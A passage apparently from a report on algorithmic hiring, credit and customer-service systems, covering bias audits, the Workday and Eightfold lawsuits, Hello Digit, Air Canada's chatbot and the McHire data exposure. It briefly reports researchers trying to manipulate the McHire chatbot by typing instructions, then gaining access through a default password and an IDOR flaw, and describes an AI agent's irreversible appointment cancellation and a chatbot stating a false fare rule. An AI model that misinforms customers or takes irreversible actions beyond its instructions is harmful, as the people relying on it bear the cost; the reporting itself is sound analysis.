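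Missing data make all these numbers uncertain. Only 40.2% of applicants stated their race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the affected positions, since more than half of all positions had too little data to test. Applicants who stated their race may also have differed from those who didn't. Many applicants were outside the United States, with London the most common city, so the four-fifths guideline is often only a benchmark here, not the law that applied.

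The study doesn't establish why the gaps arose. Applicants never gave the games a name or a résumé, but Bana guesses that some of the behaviour the games record works as a proxy for race. A friend of hers pointed out that someone at the poverty line may have a very different attitude to risk from someone who has never missed a meal. Another possible cause is that the employees the models learned from weren't diverse. The researchers also couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps, a question that Upstart's monitor was able to investigate.

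The data end in December 2022, four months after Harver acquired pymetrics, so they can't show how pymetrics's current models perform. Harver did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

### Rejection by every employer

Someone who applies to four companies may get fewer than four separate judgments if the companies use the same vendor. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one employer, and an applicant to two jobs that share a model gets the same score twice. Different models can also produce similar results because they use the same stored game results. An applicant keeps those results for 330 days, even if they played on a bad day.

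Bommasani and colleagues call it "systemic rejection" when the models recommend a person for none of the positions they applied to. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. About 36,000 people applied to four positions but only 522 applied to ten, so the 4% represents about 21 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to just one position.

Some people would be unlucky everywhere even if every decision were independent. For a person who applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the chance is

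(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ).

If each position rejects 41.8% of its applicants, the chance of four rejections is 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The observed 10% is roughly three times that. The study's own baseline uses the selection rate of each position a person applied to, and the observed rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

To see whether ordinary hiring looks the same, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US employers between 2019 and 2021. For the reanalysis, they treated applications with the same name and other key details as coming from one person.

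| Applications per invented person | No callback at all | Expected if decisions were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.4% |

Overall, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore come from having one vendor assess everybody.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Four careful recruiters working separately might all reject the same weak candidate, so some of the extra rejections might have happened without a shared vendor. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. People also tend to stop applying once they find a job, so those with many applications may include an unusual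 number whom earlier employers rejected.

A simulation avoids this last problem. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models and got usable results for 939 of them. Even the least successful of the 939 got 52 recommendations, though real applicants apply for far fewer than 495 kinds of job.

The researchers then drew up a more realistic list for each person. It contained the models that had screened that person, plus every model that had screened anyone else assessed by one of those models. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. The researchers picked models at random from each list and measured the share of people rejected by all of them. That share fell below 0.1% only when each person faced 25 models, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

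An applicant can't easily use this result, because they may not know which vendor an employer uses until the employer sends them a link to the games. Even a recommendation only gets their application read by a person. Bana advises people to apply widely, since more applications through the same vendor may not lead to a new assessment.

### The Barcelona employment agency

Adding everything together can hide disparities within a single organisation too. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers' vacancies. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, which audits algorithms, and did the work as part of an EU research project on discrimination in recommendation systems. The process has seven stages:

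1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst enters them into TalentClue, a recruitment platform from an outside vendor.
5. TalentClue returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. The hiring figure is uncertain because the agency doesn't systematically record what happens after it hands over a shortlist. An organisation might still publish such an overall figure as proof of fairness, but the shortlists looked less equal when separated by kind of vacancy.

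| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women were also matched with lower-paid vacancies. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men. It was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors, so their choice of sector can't fully explain the gap.

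The gap between women and men was widest among candidates aged 46 to 55. Analysts shortlisted 10.4% of the women in that group and 13.3% of the men. The data contained nobody over 55, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the dataset.

No one can tell how much of this came from the software. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The agency was responsible for the process, but the vendor did not tell it or Galdón-Clavell how the platform matches and ranks people. The agency also kept no record of whom a search left out, and its analysts didn't document their keywords or their reasons for choosing people.

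The dataset also lacks information on skills and work experience, and 24% of the records don't give the candidate's gender. Education may explain part of the difference between women and men. More women than men had degrees, and analysts shortlisted candidates with higher education about 40% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level jobs.

The result also depends on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Galdón-Clavell concludes that deployers should monitor such systems continuously, with help from outside evaluators. Organisations like Eticas would gain work from this advice, but the figures support it, because an audit in 2017 would have given a very different impression of the agency from one in 2022.

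### What New York City's bias audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers may use a covered tool to screen applicants or employees seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

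For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combined groups such as Black women. *Null Compliance* calls this a "disparate impact audit" because the calculations cover only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender. They do not cover age, so a compliant audit could miss both the pattern in Barcelona and a rule like the one iTutorGroup allegedly used.

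Nor does a bad result oblige the employer to do anything under this law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official guidance, points out that other laws against discrimination still apply. It also makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for having the audit done. (The lawsuits against the vendors Workday and Eightfold test vendors' responsibility under other laws.)

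Under the Rules of the City of New York, *§ 5-302 Data Requirements* lets an employer rely on a bias audit that pools data from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The city's guidance adds that the employers in the pool need not have hired for the same type of position. In a worked example in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, a vendor gives an auditor data from multiple employers, and the auditor calculates a single impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. A reader can't tell from this figure whether the ratio was about 0.84 at every employer or much lower at one.

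Suppose 50,000 people, half of them Black and half White, apply to a vendor's clients. At one small client, the tool selects 75 of 250 Black applicants and 150 of 250 White applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.5. Everywhere else it selects half of each group. The pooled rates are 49.8% for Black applicants and 50.1% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.99. The small client has contributed its data and can publish the 0.99 as its own audit result.

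The rules set only a minimum, so an employer can ask for more. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report each position separately. Bana suggests that employers regularly let a random group of applicants past the software and see how they do. Positions with few applicants are harder to report separately, but an auditor could combine several years of data for the same job before combining different jobs.

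### Who publishes an audit, and who checks

Employers have considerable freedom to decide that New York City's AI hiring law doesn't cover them. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit, even if recruiters seldom look below the top scores.

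Few employers have published an audit report. *Null Compliance* looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from 5%, according to Galdón-Clavell's summary. Of the published audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, from about 2% of the Fortune 500. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the employer may not use a covered tool. The high pass rate doesn't show that most tools are fair, because employers with bad results have a reason not to publish and pooling data can turn a bad result into a good one.

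The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring software. The hotline misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

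The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though these were not formal findings. They concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when making its decisions. Each violation can cost an employer up to $1,500 a day.

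The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But the number of complaints is a poor guide to compliance, because most of the test calls were misrouted and applicants may not know that software assessed them unless the employer obeys the law and tells them.

The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and ask the technology office for help. It declined to research why it receives so few complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found.

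## Who answers for a decision, and how it can be contested

Even a job applicant who discovers that software rejected them may struggle to find out who is responsible. The employer may say that it can't see how the vendor's model produced the score. The vendor may say that it only supplies software, and that the employer chose the settings and made the decision. Both answers can be true, as in the case of Barcelona's employment agency, which was responsible for its shortlists but didn't know how its vendor's platform ranked people.

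The vendor, the employer and the applicant also hold different parts of the evidence. The vendor has the model and often stores the scores, while the employer knows which features it switched on and whom it hired. The applicant has only a rejection email, but in a US age discrimination case based on disparate impact, the applicant must show a significant disparity and prove that a specific practice caused it.

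Vendor contracts can leave the deployer paying most of a legal claim. Suppose an employer pays $100,000 a year for screening software, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the employer settles a discrimination claim for $2 million, it can recover at most $100,000 from the vendor, even if the model caused the whole disparity. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, warns about contracts that limit liability to subscription fees and also disclaim any promise of legal compliance.

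The patients suing over nH Predict can cite plan documents that named the people who would decide. Job applicants have no such document, so some have sued vendors directly. One group is suing Workday under discrimination law, and another is suing Eightfold under the law on consumer reports. No court has found that either company broke the law.

### Workday as the employer's agent

Workday sells software that employers use to advertise jobs and process applications. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which is the only defendant. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters. The plaintiffs argue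 that the speed suggests automated screening, and that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have revealed his race.

Workday was not the employer in any of these applications, so Mobley needed another reason why discrimination law should apply to it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected his claim that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds employees for employers, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. But she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent. Epstein Becker Green reports that she relied partly on a 1984 appeals court decision that an agent can be liable in its own right when an employer delegates traditional functions to it. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and Mobley alleged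 that Workday's customers had delegated it to the software.

Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort people by age and refuses to interview anyone above a certain age. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the software only applies the employer's rule. By the same reasoning, Workday would not be liable if an employer used its platform to apply an age limit like the one iTutorGroup allegedly used, but it might be liable if its own model gave older applicants lower scores.

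The judge was also worried about a gap in the law. If a vendor deliberately designed its software to reject older people and didn't tell the employers, the employers would not have intended to discriminate. Unless the vendor was their agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to a wish to avoid such loopholes. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, though, so the case is about disparate impact. She also assumed that his allegations were true, as judges do at this stage.

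### Who can join the age claim

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age claim as a collective action, which includes only people who opt in. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. They qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, did not recommend them, and either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

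Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, so the group has no members. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin replied that someone with a "low" match could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the two sides to work out whether "fair" and "good" would count too. If, for example, a fifth of the people the tool scored got "strong" and a fifth got "low", the group could include anywhere from 20% to 80% of them.

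Mobley's complaint also alleges that the Workday Assessment Connector can learn that an employer disfavours a protected group and then recommend fewer people from that group. It says the connector brings in assessments from pymetrics. Workday told the court that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI. If that is right, a rejected applicant may have to deal with three companies, each of which can blame the other two.

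Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform during the period, and argued that an invitation to join the case could reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin rejected that argument, writing, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." She also held that the plaintiffs didn't have to show they would have got the jobs, because losing an equal chance to compete is enough to ask for an order stopping the practice. People who want money, though, may have to show that they were qualified.

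Workday also objected that its tools' effects could vary between employers. Lin let the plaintiffs rely on the combined effect for now. This helps them sue together but may weaken their statistics, because pooling results across employers can hide disparities, as it did in the pymetrics data. Testing each employer separately would expose those disparities but also support Workday's argument that there is no single practice for a court to judge.

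### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination law's ban on disparate impact doesn't protect job applicants. Lin rejected that argument on 6 March 2026, Epstein Becker Green reports. A ruling for Workday would have removed the basis of the age discrimination collective action.

In May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege may protect some of the data from Workday's own bias tests, because Workday prepared it at its lawyers' direction, but doesn't protect the underlying facts about how the tools performed. A vendor may therefore be able to withhold an unfavourable test from the people it concerns, who would have to repeat the analysis from raw data.

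In the most far-reaching ruling, on 22 June, Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law doesn't apply when people outside the state seek jobs outside the state. Her reason was that Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a republished Reuters story. She also held that Workday's liability under that law doesn't depend on its customer's liability, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. So if an Ohio applicant seeks a job with an Ohio employer, California law might apply to the vendor but not to the employer.

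The same ruling allowed a claim about proxies for disability to proceed. Jill Hughes, a plaintiff who has asthma and survived cancer, alleges that hiring software can treat employment gaps or signs of medical leave as indicators of illness. Someone who spent a year in treatment could lose points for the gap without ever mentioning cancer. But the judge has not endorsed this theory. Workday argued only that Hughes lacked permission to add it to the case, not that her allegations were insufficient, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

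Lin did rule for Workday on some points. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. For the same reason, she struck the theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using such tools on its own applicants.

Workday says all the claims are false. It told Reuters that its technology looks "only at job qualifications, not protected traits", that it tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups, and that its tools don't make hiring decisions.

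### Workday's filings of November 2026

On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent everyone affected in a class action. They cited a Workday witness's testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications.

A long run of rejections proves little by itself. If each of 100 applications had an average chance of success, and the outcomes were independent, only about one person in 2,700 would get no offers. But if the jobs were competitive and each application had a 2% chance, about 13% would get none. Mobley's experience is a good reason to examine the software, but it can't show whether the software caused his rejections.

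Workday responded on 10 November, opposing the class action and asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of them. The plaintiffs' declarations covered 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. According to Workday, people reported the same rejections or silence from both groups of employers.

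If those numbers are correct, more than four-fifths of the employers could not have used the disputed features on these applicants. That seriously weakens the idea that a person can tell from a fast or unexplained rejection that an algorithm made it. It doesn't show that the features are fair, because most applications fail with or without AI. Only a comparison of success rates by age would show whether the software treats older people differently.

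Workday also disputes that the plaintiffs are challenging a single system. Besides Candidate Skills Match, they challenge Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It argues that because the customer's recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent.

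According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company handed over doesn't include it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. These are serious gaps in an age discrimination case, but applicants never had the missing information. In 2025, Workday told the court that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with their consent, look up an individual's Candidate Skills Match score. Lin suggested estimating ages from details such as graduation years. Without both scores and ages, neither side can show whether there was a disparity.

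Lin will hear arguments on both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their claims individually. Few are likely to, since each would need expert evidence about software used by many employers.

### Whether applicants can see and correct their scores

The lawsuit against Eightfold concerns secrecy rather than bias, so it does not need statistics. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, who applied for jobs in California, sued the company on 20 January 2026. They allege that it gathered applicants' social media profiles, location data and online activity without their knowledge, and scored them from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software allegedly also attached labels such as "team player" and "introvert". National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and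 Consumer Reports* (2026) notes that the complaint alleges employers often discard low-ranked candidates before a person looks at their application.

"I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," Kistler told the New York Times, according to National Law Review. The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers background checks for employers as well as credit reports. If the scores are "consumer reports" under the Act, employers would have to tell applicants about them, get their permission, and notify them before rejecting them because of a score. Vendors would need reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy and a way to investigate disputes, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

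Suppose a vendor's profile wrongly shows that an applicant's last job ended in 2019 instead of 2024, which lowers their score from 4 to 2. At present, the applicant may never find out. Under the Act, they could see the date and have the vendor correct it before the employer decides. The right to a correction would help less with a label such as "introvert", since no document can prove it wrong. It would also do little for someone whose data is accurate but whose score is unfair because of the model.

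In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the Act doesn't apply to software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The company denies the allegations and says its platform uses only data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide.

The ruling may depend heavily on where Eightfold got its data. If it used only résumés and employers' own files, its product would resemble an internal tool, but adding information from elsewhere would make Eightfold look more like a company that sells background checks. The court may also have to consider an exemption for information solely about a consumer's dealings with the company making the report.

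Some people think a lawsuit is the wrong way to settle this dispute, even if the plaintiffs are right about the facts. TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators, rather than a decades-old law, should determine how far developers' responsibility extends. The CFPB took the opposite view in 2024, issuing guidance that the law covers algorithmic scores used in employment. It withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the law did not change.

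The plaintiffs' theory could be expensive for vendors. The Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, and plaintiffs don't have to show bias. One such violation for each of a million applicants would bring damages of $100 million to $1 billion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's motion on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by September, according to Epstein Becker Green.

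### The Apple Card inquiry

Lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit, but they can follow the law on discrimination and still explain their decisions badly. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. He complained that customer service staff blamed the algorithm and couldn't explain the difference. Other couples reported similar gaps. The bank Goldman Sachs, not Apple, issued the card and set the limits.

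In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (March 2021), New York's Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. For the customers who had complained, the bank could identify the factors behind its decisions, such as income, debts and missed payments.

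The department concluded that a lender doesn't have to treat authorised users like account holders. Spouses who share their finances may therefore get different credit limits, although many customers had assumed they should get the same one. For example, if a husband opened a credit card 15 years ago and added his wife as an authorised user, he has the longer record as a borrower, even though they spend and repay as a household. A lender that assesses each person separately may offer him more.

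The department nevertheless criticised weaknesses in customer service and transparency. Earnest's allegedly inaccurate notices could have led borrowers to fix the wrong problem. Because Apple Card's decisions were not well explained, lawful decisions looked discriminatory, and the suspicion lasted 16 months, until the regulator published its findings.

### Liability for clinical AI

In medicine, the doctor who signs a note or an order is often the easiest person to blame. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, published a framework in October 2026 that gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when they have little control over how it is developed and deployed, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems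 join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

Epic chose the definition of sepsis behind its alert, and a hospital committee at Michigan chose the threshold for sending one. A doctor on the ward could only decide how to respond to the alerts that appeared. If the software missed a case, the patient's family might blame the doctor because they had never met anyone from Epic or the committee.

The AMA's framework sets out its own position and doesn't bind any court, though the headline of Vaidya's article could give the impression that the law has changed. The AMA's members would benefit if liability moved to vendors and hospitals.

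### The law in the United States

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in his case and cited its guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted. The CFPB has also dropped the theory in credit. Private plaintiffs can still use the theory in employment cases, so lawsuits like Mobley's now matter more.

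States have passed their own laws on AI in employment, which Epstein Becker Green summarises.

| Law | In effect from | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California civil rights rules | October 2025 | Apply state discrimination law to automated systems that make or facilitate employment decisions |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Employers must tell applicants and employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring or firing |
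| Texas | January 2026 | Bans the use of AI with intent to discriminate |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Requires notice and disclosure when automated technology helps make important decisions |
| California privacy rules | January 2027 | People can opt out when technology replaces human decision-making, unless the employer documents an exception |
| Connecticut | October 2027 | Employers must disclose which tool they use on applicants, what it is for and what data it analyses |

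The same software can be lawful under one state's AI law and unlawful under another's. Suppose an employer's résumé screen has an impact ratio of 0.72 for women, but nobody intended to discriminate. The Texas law wouldn't apply, because it requires intent. In Illinois, the disparity alone could make the employer liable, and failing to tell applicants about the AI would be a separate violation. California's rules can also cover the vendor as the employer's agent, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. The California rules let agencies consider whether anyone tested the system for bias, which gives both companies a reason to test it.

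Colorado originally went further than any of these. Its 2024 law would have required employers to assess the risks of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a court suspended enforcement. In May, the legislature replaced the law with one that mainly requires notice and disclosure. Applicants can learn from a notice that software assessed them, but they may still not learn their score or why it was low.

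The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. The most comprehensive draft bill so far would stop states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States could still regulate how employers use AI, so the laws in the table would probably survive.

### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats software for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. The duties for such systems include record-keeping, human oversight and checks on training data. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them until December 2027.

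EU data protection law already limits decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect people. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can often ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. The German credit agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, a borrower might have had to ask the lender to explain a score that only the agency understood.

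## When software acts instead of advising

A credit score like SCHUFA's has no effect until a lender acts on it, but other software acts directly. Some businesses now use agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools to take actions such as sending messages, changing records or moving money. Simpler programs have moved money and answered customers for years, and some of their failures would apply to agents too.

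Suppose a clinic lets an AI agent manage its appointments. A patient writes that she can't come on Tuesday unless it's after three, and the agent cancels her Tuesday appointment and gives the slot to someone on the waiting list. If the software had only suggested this, a receptionist might have reread the message. Instead, the mistake takes effect within seconds. The clinic can't fully undo it, because to take the slot back it would have to cancel on the second patient.

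The agent also writes in the clinic's name. If it tells the patient that cancelling is free when the clinic charges $50, the clinic may have to waive the fee. The agent can read the calendar and the patient list, so anyone who steals its login can read them too.

### Hello Digit's savings transfers

Hello Digit charged $5 a month for an app that moved money from customers' checking accounts into savings without asking each time. An algorithm decided when to transfer money and how much. The company advertised that the app "never transfers more than you can afford", but the CFPB found that its transfers routinely overdrew customers' accounts and that their banks charged them fees.

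One cause was old data. *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine Against Consumer Budget-Management Fintech Company* (Goodman and Tilley, 2022) reports the CFPB's allegation that the company knew its algorithm sometimes relied on stale or inaccurate information. Suppose the app reads a balance of $200 in the morning, a $170 electricity payment leaves the account at noon, and the app moves $50 into savings in the afternoon. The account is now overdrawn by $20, and the bank charges a $35 fee. If the app had only suggested saving $50, a customer who remembered the bill would have ignored the suggestion.

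According to Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings* (2022), Hello Digit estimated that its service caused overdrafts for 1% to 2% of its users. The company received complaints about overdrafts every day, and nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests from 2017 onwards.

The company had promised to pay these fees, but until at least mid-2020 it reimbursed each customer for no more than two overdrafts. It also refused to reimburse customers who had disconnected their bank account or cancelled their subscription because of an overdraft, according to NAFCU's *Algorithmic Action* (2022). Customers who stopped the transfers after the first fee could therefore lose their reimbursement for it.

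In August 2022, the CFPB ordered Hello Digit to pay a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 to customers whose requests for overdraft reimbursement it had refused, according to the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*. At $35 a fee, $68,145 would cover about 1,950 overdrafts, less than 3% of all the requests. Hello Digit may have paid most of the other requests, or its transfers may not have caused those overdrafts.

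Hello Digit agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. The violation was deception, and the CFPB found that the company had known about the algorithm's limits from the start (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2022). The order penalised the company for promising customers that errors would cost them nothing, so it doesn't set an acceptable error rate for software that moves money.

### Air Canada's chatbot

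On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund six days later. Air Canada refused because its policy, which was stated correctly on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, didn't allow applications after travel.

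Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it would in effect make the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

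Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The decision contains two addition mistakes of $10 each. Its own figures give damages of $670.88.)

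Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so it's unclear whether a language model invented the rule or the chatbot repeated a sentence somebody had written. Either way, the website gave two different answers to the same question, and the airline had failed to make sure they matched. An employee who misremembers a rule might mislead a few callers before a colleague notices, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

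The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also leaves open whether a company could protect itself through its contract terms. Air Canada tried to rely on its own terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

### The exposure at McDonald's hiring chatbot

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through a website called McHire, where a chatbot named Olivia collects applicants' contact details, asks which shifts they can work and gives them a personality test. The vendor is Paradox.ai. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the site after reading complaints about Olivia's nonsensical replies. They explain what they found in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

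They first tried to manipulate Olivia by typing instructions into the chat, but this failed because the chatbot seemed to be restricted to set replies. They then noticed a login link for Paradox staff and entered "123456" as both the username and the password, which gave them administrator access to a test restaurant.

From there, they saw that the site looked up each applicant's record by number. Their own test application was roughly number 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the site sent them a real applicant's name and contact details without checking whether their account had permission to see that record. Security specialists call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, the "IDOR" in the title. The response also included a token for logging in as the applicant, so an intruder might also have been able to act as that person.

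An ordinary web form could have had the same weak password and missing check. The chatbot increased the number of applicants exposed because it collected applications from thousands of restaurants in one system. If each franchisee had kept its own files, a guessed password would have exposed only a single restaurant's applicants.

The researchers wrote that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) disputes the scale, stating that most of the chat records contained no personal information. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal information. Paradox also said that its logs showed no other outsiders using the account and that no Social Security numbers were exposed. The 64 million figure is best read as the number of records that could be accessed, and there is no evidence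 that anyone stole them.

The password stopped working within two hours of the researchers' report. Nobody had used the test account since 2019, and Paradox admitted that it should have shut the account down. The company's regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, had missed the problem.

Paradox had also passed audits for two demanding security standards in 2019, but an employer that relied only on those certificates would not have known about its security problems. Paradox told Krebs on Security (2025) that its contractors weren't held to the same standards as its own staff at the time of the audits. Krebs also found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox developer in June 2025, including a seven-digit one that the developer had at one point used for several other large employers' accounts. Paradox said few of the stolen passwords still worked.

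### Replit's deleted database

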